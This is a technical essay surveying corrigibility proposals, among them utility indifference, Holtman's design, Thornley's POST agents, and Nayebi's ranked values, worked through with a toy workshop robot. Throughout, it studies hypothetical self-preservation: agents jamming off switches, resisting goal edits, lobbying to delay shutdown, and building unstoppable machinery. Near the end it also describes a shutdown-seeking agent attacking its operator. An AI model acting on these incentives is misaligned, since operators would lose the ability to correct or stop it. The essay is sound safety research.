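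They use an adversary because joint AIXI's own policy lies outside its hypothesis class, so they can guarantee little about the actions it will take. The real agent might never produce the troublesome series, so they don't know whether it would learn to behave well in ordinary worlds. They prove nothing about death, shutdown or a change of goals.

Under their definition, however, Joint AIXI uses its model of itself to update its beliefs but still plans by taking the best action at every later step. Suppose that it gives 99% of its weight to a program in which the anvil stops the arm for good, and 1% to one in which the robot carries on working. When it plans beyond the anvil, it considers the action "work". The first program rules out this action, so supposing that it occurs leaves only the second program. Planning this way discards the robot's almost correct belief about its own end. The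 robot values the rest of its life at 8 and dropping the anvil at 8.2, so it drops the anvil.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops joint prediction much further. Each hypothesis, which it calls a "universe", describes the agent and its environment together. The agent can therefore learn about other agents from its own behaviour, and about itself from theirs. The paper proves that a prior favouring simple universes makes an agent's policy informative about its environment, because a universe with similar agents is shorter to describe. This gives some support to the commenter who thought AIXItl machines in one room would explain their own records and their neighbours' with a shared routine.

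Most of the paper's applications concern cooperation. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of an agent each choose whether to cooperate. In ordinary game theory, each copy should betray the other, because neither choice causes the other. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice cooperates, because it expects the copy to choose the same way.

The paper also introduces the reflective universal inductor, an alternative to reflective oracles. This predictor can make predictions about universes whose agents use the same predictor. With either construction, the agent's hypothesis class can include its own policy, which was not possible with joint AIXI. If the true universe has some weight in the mixture, the agent's predictions of its percepts and its own actions converge to the truth.

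An appendix lists what a theory of embedded intelligence should achieve but explicitly leaves out the possibility that the agent or its environment might modify the agent's policy. The anvil and the technician are both cases of such modification. The paper therefore derives nothing about self-preservation or goal preservation, even though its agents model themselves more fully than any of the earlier agents do.

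Its basic planning rule also has joint AIXI's difficulty. To find the best response, the agent replaces the self-model in its forecast with the policy it is evaluating and assumes that this policy will stay in force. The paper also describes agents that plan only a few steps ahead. If such an agent used its self-model for everything beyond those steps, as Self-AIXI does, it could account for a broken processor. With one-step planning and a 99% belief that the anvil is fatal, dropping the anvil would be worth about 1.1, and the robot would keep working.

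### What happens to the reward afterwards

An agent can therefore model itself without protecting itself. To protect itself, it must use its predictions about its own future when it plans, and it must have a reason to prefer the future in which it survives.

Suppose the workshop robot knows for certain that the anvil will end its computation, and plans accordingly, but reward keeps arriving through its cable afterwards, at an average of *r* per step, and its formula counts that reward. Dropping the anvil then yields a total reward of 1 + 9*r*, which is more than 8 when *r* exceeds 7/9, or about 0.78. In Ring and Orseau's example *r* is 0, so the agent guards its code. If a second robot took over the bolts and the reward program kept sending 0.8 per step, the first robot would drop the anvil even though it knew this would end its computation.

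Subtracting 1 from every reward would not change this choice as long as the rewards after the robot's end also fell by 1. If the robot instead received no percepts after its end, the subtraction would make it prefer to die, as in Martin and colleagues' analysis. A self-model would only make it better at finding a way to die.

The operators might try to use *r* to make the robot accept shutdown. If someone is certain to press the switch after the current step, leaving it alone is worth 0.8 + 9*r* and jamming it is worth 7.2, so the robot leaves it alone when *r* is above about 0.71. With *r* at 0.75, it would accept the shutdown and still avoid the anvil. But this works only because jamming the switch takes a whole step of work. If jamming it reduced the robot's reward by only 0.1, the robot would leave the switch alone only when *r* was above about 0.79, and at that level it would also drop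 the anvil.

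## Whether an agent can accept shutdown and still protect its goals

Paying the workshop robot after its end makes it leave the switch alone only within a narrow range of payments. The 2012 post proposed a more direct remedy, which was meant to protect the robot's goals as well. nigerweiss imagines a program ω with a dangerous utility function U, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and replaces U with

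$$U'=\begin{cases}U & \text{if }\omega\text{ exists}\\ \varnothing & \text{if }\omega\text{ does not exist}\end{cases}$$

The new agent was supposed to be entirely indifferent to its own existence. It would let people turn it off and have no reason to deceive them, but it would still resist changes to its utility function. The post doesn't define the symbol Ø.

AIXI could not apply the condition "if ω exists", because none of its hypotheses contains the program that chooses its actions. The remedy therefore needs a realistic agent, which it makes indifferent to shutdown, whereas AIXI looked easy to switch off because it could not model its own end.

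### What "undefined" could mean

If Ø means 0, survival matters again, and the robot jams the switch once it thinks a press is more than about 11% likely.

Ø could instead mean that the robot can't compare a future in which it exists with one in which it doesn't. It then has no preference between working and being off, as nigerweiss wanted. But almost every action carries some risk of a fatal accident, and the robot can't assign a value to that outcome. If one incomparable outcome makes a whole option incomparable, the robot can't rank any two actions. It needs another rule for risky choices, which the post doesn't supply.

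Ø could also be an instruction to judge each action only by the futures in which the robot survives. The robot would then leave the switch alone, but it would also be reckless. Suppose an action has a 99% chance of destroying the robot and a 1% chance of leaving it with a reward of 1 forever. Under this rule the action is worth 10. Working is worth 8, so the robot takes the risk.

| Meaning of Ø | Switch, if a press is 50% likely | Anvil, if it is 50% likely to be fatal |
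|---|---|---|
| 0 | Jams it (7.2 against 4.4) | Keeps working (8 against 4.1) |
| No comparison | No ranking | No ranking |
| Ignore futures without the robot | Leaves it alone (8 against 7.2) | Drops the anvil (8.2 against 8) |

Whether the robot protects its goals depends on what counts as ω. In the technician example, the edit would stop the robot from working. If the edited program is still ω, the robot scores that future by U, finds it nearly worthless and keeps the technician out. If the edited program is something else, the edit ends ω's existence, and a robot that is indifferent to its end will let the technician in.

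The designers could count anything running on the robot's hardware as ω. The robot would then resist the edit. It would still accept being scrapped, but if the operators planned to switch it off at night and restart it with new goals in the morning, it would foresee ω existing for years without doing any work, and would jam the switch.

### Compensating the agent for a press

Utility indifference makes the agent indifferent to whether a particular button is pressed, without changing its attitude to any other danger. Soares and colleagues study it in a three-step model. The agent takes an action *a*₁, makes an observation *o* that tells it whether the programmers have pressed the button, and then takes a second action *a*₂. The programmers provide one utility function, U<sub>N</sub>, for the agent's normal task and another, U<sub>S</sub>, that rewards a proper shutdown.

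Applying U<sub>N</sub> before a press and U<sub>S</sub> after it isn't enough. Suppose that the workshop robot expects 7.2 from later work, and U<sub>S</sub> gives it 1 for a clean stop. It has a reason to prevent the press. If a clean stop were worth 20, it would have a reason to cause one. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will pay to prevent a press if the reward for stopping is low enough, and will pay to cause one if it is high enough. They therefore add a correcting term *f*:

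$$U=\begin{cases}U_N(a_1,o,a_2) & \text{not pressed}\\ U_S(a_1,o,a_2)+f(a_1) & \text{pressed}\end{cases}$$

$$f(a_1)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{not pressed};a_1]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid\text{pressed};a_1]$$

The first part of *f* compensates the agent for the work it would have done, and the second removes whatever it expects to gain from shutting down. In the example, *f* is 7.2 − 1 = 6.2. A press followed by a clean stop is therefore worth 7.2, the same as no press, so the robot won't give up a step of work to jam the switch. Once someone has pressed the switch, *f* is a constant and can't affect the robot's next choice. If the robot is holding a heavy casting, lowering it safely is worth 7.2 and dropping it is worth 6.2, so the robot lowers it and stops.

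Such a robot could also avoid the anvil. It is compensated when the button is pressed but not when an anvil crushes it, so it counts the work it could no longer do as a loss. Training alone could not reliably produce this difference in how the robot treats anvils and switches.

The compensation also explains why an indifferent agent does nothing to make other machines obey a shutdown command. Suppose the robot can save a moment by building a crane that won't stop when someone presses the button, so that U<sub>S</sub> gives 0 instead of 1. The amount that *f* subtracts also drops by 1, so a press is still worth 7.2 and the robot builds the crane. Yudkowsky and Fallenstein raised the same objection to Armstrong's original version of the idea.

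A second failure, similar to the recklessness of the robot that ignores futures without itself, arises because the indifferent agent plans as if nobody will press the button. In an example from Soares and colleagues, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. But the agent could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. If the button stays unpressed, the coin must have landed heads, so the agent values building the arm at 10. It acts as if arranging a shutdown after bad news prevented the bad news. An agent that can't reach its button might plan to do something destructive whenever it is disappointed, so that people would press the button for it.

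Soares and colleagues suggest that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical outcomes might fix the coin problem. They think the neglect of shutdown behaviour is harder to fix, because the compensation that causes it is central to the method.

An indifferent agent that foresees changes to itself would protect only part of its utility function. It would let anyone who pressed the button switch it from U<sub>N</sub> to U<sub>S</sub>. It would stop a technician from changing U<sub>N</sub> in some other way, but it would do nothing to stop a vandal from deleting U<sub>S</sub>.

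### An agent that protects its own off switch

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, traces part of this weakness to the model used by Soares and colleagues, which places the utility function outside the world, where nothing can alter it. Holtman instead stores the agent's reward function inside the world. At each step the agent maximises the function it finds there, and it plans as a realistic agent.

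Holtman's agent also receives compensation when someone presses the button:

$$f_c(x)=V(R_N,x)-V(R_S,x)$$

Here *x* is the state of the world at the press. The first term is what an agent with the normal reward function R<sub>N</sub> could still have earned, and the second is what an agent with an intact shutdown function R<sub>S</sub> would earn. If a vandal has altered R<sub>S</sub> so that the robot will drop the casting, the robot expects its shutdown to earn 0 under the original R<sub>S</sub>, but *f<sub>c</sub>* still subtracts the 1 that an intact robot would have earned. A press is then worth 6.2 instead of 7.2, so the robot has a reason to keep the vandal out as long as there is some chance of a press.

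The simulations show both effects in a car factory that runs for 25 steps. At each step the agent can build ten petrol cars, build ten electric cars, or build nine petrol cars and lobby the public. A petrol car earns 2 until the public presses a button to stop petrol production, and loses 2 afterwards. An electric car always earns 1. Without lobbying, the public presses the button after six steps.

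The agent without compensation lobbied to delay the button press whenever it had any influence. If each act of lobbying delays the press by 0.6 steps, the agent gives up one petrol car, worth 2, and gains about 6 before discounting. When each act could delay the press by 1.5 steps or more, the people never pressed the button in the factory's lifetime. The agent with *f<sub>c</sub>* didn't lobby at any of the five levels of influence shown, and it switched to electric cars as soon as the people pressed the button.

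Holtman then let the agent rewrite its reward function without penalty. It was indifferent to changes that would not affect its behaviour, such as raising the reward for electric cars before the button press from 1 to 1.5, because petrol cars still earned more reward. It refused to raise that reward to 2 or more. It also refused changes to R<sub>S</sub> that might have led it to keep making petrol cars after the press.

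The drawback of the compensation is that the agent invests as though nobody will ever press the button. In one run, on the last step before the press, it interrupted production to build a better petrol line, which it never used. It also would not give up one car to protect the electric-car equipment, which it would need only after the press. Holtman fixed this with a penalty of 10,000 for any state in which an agent following R<sub>S</sub> could earn too little. The penalty also stopped the agent from building a second petrol line that did not respond to stop signals. It would not stop the agent from building an unstoppable line for petrol engines, because R<sub>S</sub> counts only finished cars.

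Holtman's proofs hold only if the agent can always find a best action that leaves its reward function untouched. This condition fails if someone offers the agent enough to change the function. In one simulation, a cat offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes *f<sub>c</sub>*. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and its successor starts lobbying. With a further penalty of 10,000 for any change, the cat has to offer 5,006 cars. But an agent with such a penalty could waste resources guarding against giant meteorites, or give in to anyone who threatens to alter it.

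The agent must also gain nothing from the button itself. It left the button alone when pressing or disabling it reduced that step's production by 1%, but pressed or disabled it when doing so raised production by 1%. The main proof also assumes that the rest of the world can't detect which reward function the agent has. Without this assumption, the agent has an incentive to build a machine that sabotages the agent once its reward function switches to R<sub>S</sub>. Holtman gives an improved design for that case, but adds that an agent meeting all the formal requirements may still lobby for other reasons.

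Some dualism remains because the planner is still outside the world. The agent can foresee an anvil destroying its stored reward function, but not one that breaks the planner and leaves the reward function intact. Holtman says the design would also work with more of the agent's machinery inside the world.

Of the proposals so far, this one comes closest to what was promised in the 2012 post. The agent accepts the change of goals that the button triggers and resists other changes unless someone offers it enough in return. Designers could also write R<sub>S</sub> so that the agent accepts new goals from authorised people without shutting down. The operators would then have to protect the authorisation, since the agent would accept the same changes from anyone who stole it.

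### Why a lack of preference is fragile

Holtman also tried to balance the rewards by hand. The agent stopped lobbying when the reward for an electric car made after the press was raised to exactly 2. At 1.5 it still lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier one.

Thornley proves that this kind of balance is fragile for a wide class of agents. One theorem concerns agents whose preferences are transitive, complete and independent of which other options are available. Transitive means that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Complete means that, given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. If such an agent is indifferent between a short life and a long one, the smallest improvement to either life makes it prefer that life.

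In Thornley's example, an agent discovers facts and, between lives of equal length, prefers the one with more facts. Suppose a life can be short or long, and the agent can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either. That gives 36 pairs of one short life and one long life. The agent can be indifferent in at most six of them, because each short life can tie with only one long life. It has a preference in the other 30 or more.

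Another theorem applies to any agent that plans at least one step ahead, makes sensible choices under risk and has no objection to tampering as such. It shows that the agent will try to prevent a press of the button when it prefers the longer life, and to cause one when it prefers the shorter. The theorem leaves out what the agent would have to give up to tamper, which might deter it. But Thornley's result about patience means that even a slightly patient agent will sometimes tamper despite the loss.

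Designers can escape these theorems only by building an agent that violates one of their conditions. Utility indifference violates the condition about other options, since the compensation for a press changes with the work the agent could otherwise have done. Thornley sees some promise in that approach but points to the failures that Soares and colleagues found. He proposes giving up completeness instead.

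### Agents that don't compare long lives with short ones

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have "preferences only between same-length trajectories" (POST), where a trajectory is a possible life of the agent. Such an agent has no preference between lives of different lengths, and improving one of them doesn't create one. Thornley compares the agent to someone who chooses at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still chooses at random when the mint has chocolate chips, but always prefers mint with chips to plain mint.

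This is the meaning of Ø under which the robot can't compare existing with not existing, and Thornley supplies the missing rule for risky choices. He assumes that a competent agent assigns some probability to every possible lifespan, whichever action it takes. He then argues that an agent with no preference between two outcomes won't give up anything to make one of them more likely. It follows that the agent never gives up anything to change how long it is likely to live, a property he calls neutrality.

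His example is an agent that cares only about paperclips and can allow or resist a shutdown.

| | Paperclips in a one-step life | Paperclips in a two-step life | Chance of the two-step life | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown because resisting gives it 1.8 expected paperclips and allowing shutdown gives it 1.2. The neutral agent compares the options separately for each length of life. It allows shutdown because doing so gives one more paperclip at every length. The workshop robot would likewise leave its switch alone, because jamming it would lose a step of work however long the robot runs.

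Comparing one length at a time doesn't settle every choice. Suppose that an agent can earn its user $1 now or give that up for $3 at the next step. Taking the money now is better in a one-step life and investing is better in a two-step life. Thornley therefore derives a stronger rule, under which the agent prefers option X to option Y if

$$\sum_i u_i(X_i)>\sum_i u_i(Y_i)$$

Here *X<sub>i</sub>* is what option X gives in a life of length *i*, and *u<sub>i</sub>* is the agent's utility function for lives of that length. The sum does not weight the lengths by their probability. If a dollar counts equally at both lengths, taking the money scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. Like Holtman's agent, it plans for work it may never do, so it would invest even if it were 99% sure that someone would switch it off before the investment paid.

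Ignoring these probabilities could bring back the anvil problem. Dropping the anvil earns the workshop robot 1 in the current step instead of 0.8. If death by anvil counts as the end of its life, the robot compares lives of equal length, finds that dropping the anvil earns 0.2 more in each, and drops it even if doing so will almost certainly be fatal. The designers could avoid this by counting a life as over only when the switch is pressed. A crushed robot would then earn nothing until the switch was pressed, so the robot would keep working and still leave the switch alone.

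Thornley discusses two other ways the proposal could fail. An agent might block its switch by accident, for example by building a factory on top of the button because the site is convenient, so he suggests providing several ways to shut it down. An agent might also treat a successful act of resistance as evidence of its own power. If it expects ten paperclips at the second step after resisting, instead of two, resisting is better in a two-step life and neutrality no longer rules it out. Thornley expects, but doesn't prove, that such cases will be rare and the resistance feeble, because an agent that succeeds with little effort gets even stronger evidence of its power.

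Thornley argues that these preferences should be easier to train than a general aversion to resisting shutdown, since the agent doesn't have to learn what people count as resistance. The training method gives an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length, and hides its earlier choices so that it has to vary them at random. He reports that the method worked well in tests with simple learning agents, but the proposal is meant for far more capable ones.

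Thornley deals only with shutdown, not with changes to an agent's goals. A realistic agent with these preferences would probably resist a technician who came to make such a change. An edit that stops the workshop robot from working doesn't shorten its life, so the robot can compare the edited life with an unedited one of the same length, and it prefers to keep working. It would bar the door to the technician but not to someone who came to switch it off. The operators could therefore shut the robot down and start a new agent with different goals, provided that the robot doesn't count the new agent as a continuation of its own life.

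### Ranking obedience above the task

The proposals so far try to balance the agent's task against shutdown. A workshop paper from January 2026 gives obedience priority. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, describes an agent with five utility functions, in this order:

1. waiting for a person's approval
2. keeping the off switch usable
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding irreversible effects
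5. doing the task

The agent adds the five scores together, with weights α₁ to α₅ chosen so that the lower ones can't outweigh the higher ones. One of the required gaps is

$$\alpha_1>\alpha_3+\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\,\alpha_5$$

where *B* is the largest possible size of the task score. Suppose that *B* is 1 and the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1. Waiting for approval scores +1 and acting without it scores −1, so acting alone costs the agent 20 points. The most it could gain in return is 12 from the score for truthfulness, 5 from the score for irreversible effects and 2 from the task, or 19 in total. It therefore waits.

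Nayebi proves that in a one-round game, the best policy always waits for approval, leaves the switch usable, tells the truth and otherwise pursues its task. To show that the person also benefits, he further assumes that the person switches the agent off whenever its action looks worse than stopping, and that an immediate shutdown is not harmful on average. The agent is less useful under this policy because it asks before everything it does.

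A second theorem covers many rounds, agents that create other agents, and imperfectly learnt utilities. New agents obey the switch because the model requires them to inherit the same five utilities. By the theorem, if the agent has the right utilities and plans perfectly, the probability of a violation is zero. If it makes errors, the upper bound on that probability depends on the size of the errors, the number of rounds and the discount factor.

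This theorem holds only under very restrictive conditions. Three safety margins must each be larger than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of α₁ to α₄ and *B*α₅. One of the margins is always smaller than α₄, while the sum is always larger than 4α₄, so γ must be below 1/9. The workshop robot, with a discount factor of 0.9, is far too patient for the theorem to apply. The limit also grows quickly with the number of rounds. With γ at 0.1, the errors are multiplied by 111 over three rounds and by more than a billion over ten, so even tiny errors leave almost no guarantee. The theorem is therefore of little use for agents that make long plans, which Thornley's theorem about patience suggests are the hardest to keep from tampering.

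Nayebi's score for irreversible effects includes a penalty for the agent altering its own five utilities or getting someone else to alter them. The penalty measures the difference between what the agent expects after its action and what it would expect if it did nothing. If a technician is going to edit the program anyway, the edit happens even when the agent does nothing, so the agent incurs no penalty for allowing it. Keeping the technician out would change what happens, so it would incur the penalty. By this formula, the agent would neither change its goals nor stop anyone else from changing them, whether that person is a designer or a vandal.

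Nayebi considers attackers who overwrite the agent's values, but he looks at how to detect the result. He proves that no program can decide, for every altered agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate his safety conditions, though it is feasible to check for violations within a limited number of steps.

### Agents that want to be shut down

Designers could also make shutdown attractive, as Martin, Everitt and Hutter suggested for an agent that receives only negative rewards. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson go further and defend agents whose only final goal is to be shut down. Thornley doubts that agents which seek shutdown would be of much use, but cites both works as possible exceptions. Such an agent might be useful if it couldn't reach its own switch and its operators promised to press it when a job was done, because the workshop robot, for example, would then sort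 bolts in order to be switched off.

The main danger is that the robot finds a quicker way to get someone to press the switch. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent with a strong enough desire for shutdown might deliberately do harm so that its programmers stop it. With 1 subtracted from each reward, the workshop robot values working forever at −2 and being off at 0. Suppose it can spend one step swinging the casting at the operator, who will then switch it off. That step earns −1 and no rewards follow, so the robot prefers the attack to a lifetime of work. Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can overcome this kind of manipulation. The operators could make the switch easier to reach, but the robot would then have less reason to do the job first.

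A realistic agent that wants to be shut down protects that goal. If a technician planned to make it content to work for years, it would resist, because it would judge those years by its present goal. It would accept any edit, from anyone, that led to an earlier shutdown, regardless of how the edit affected the job it was supposed to do.
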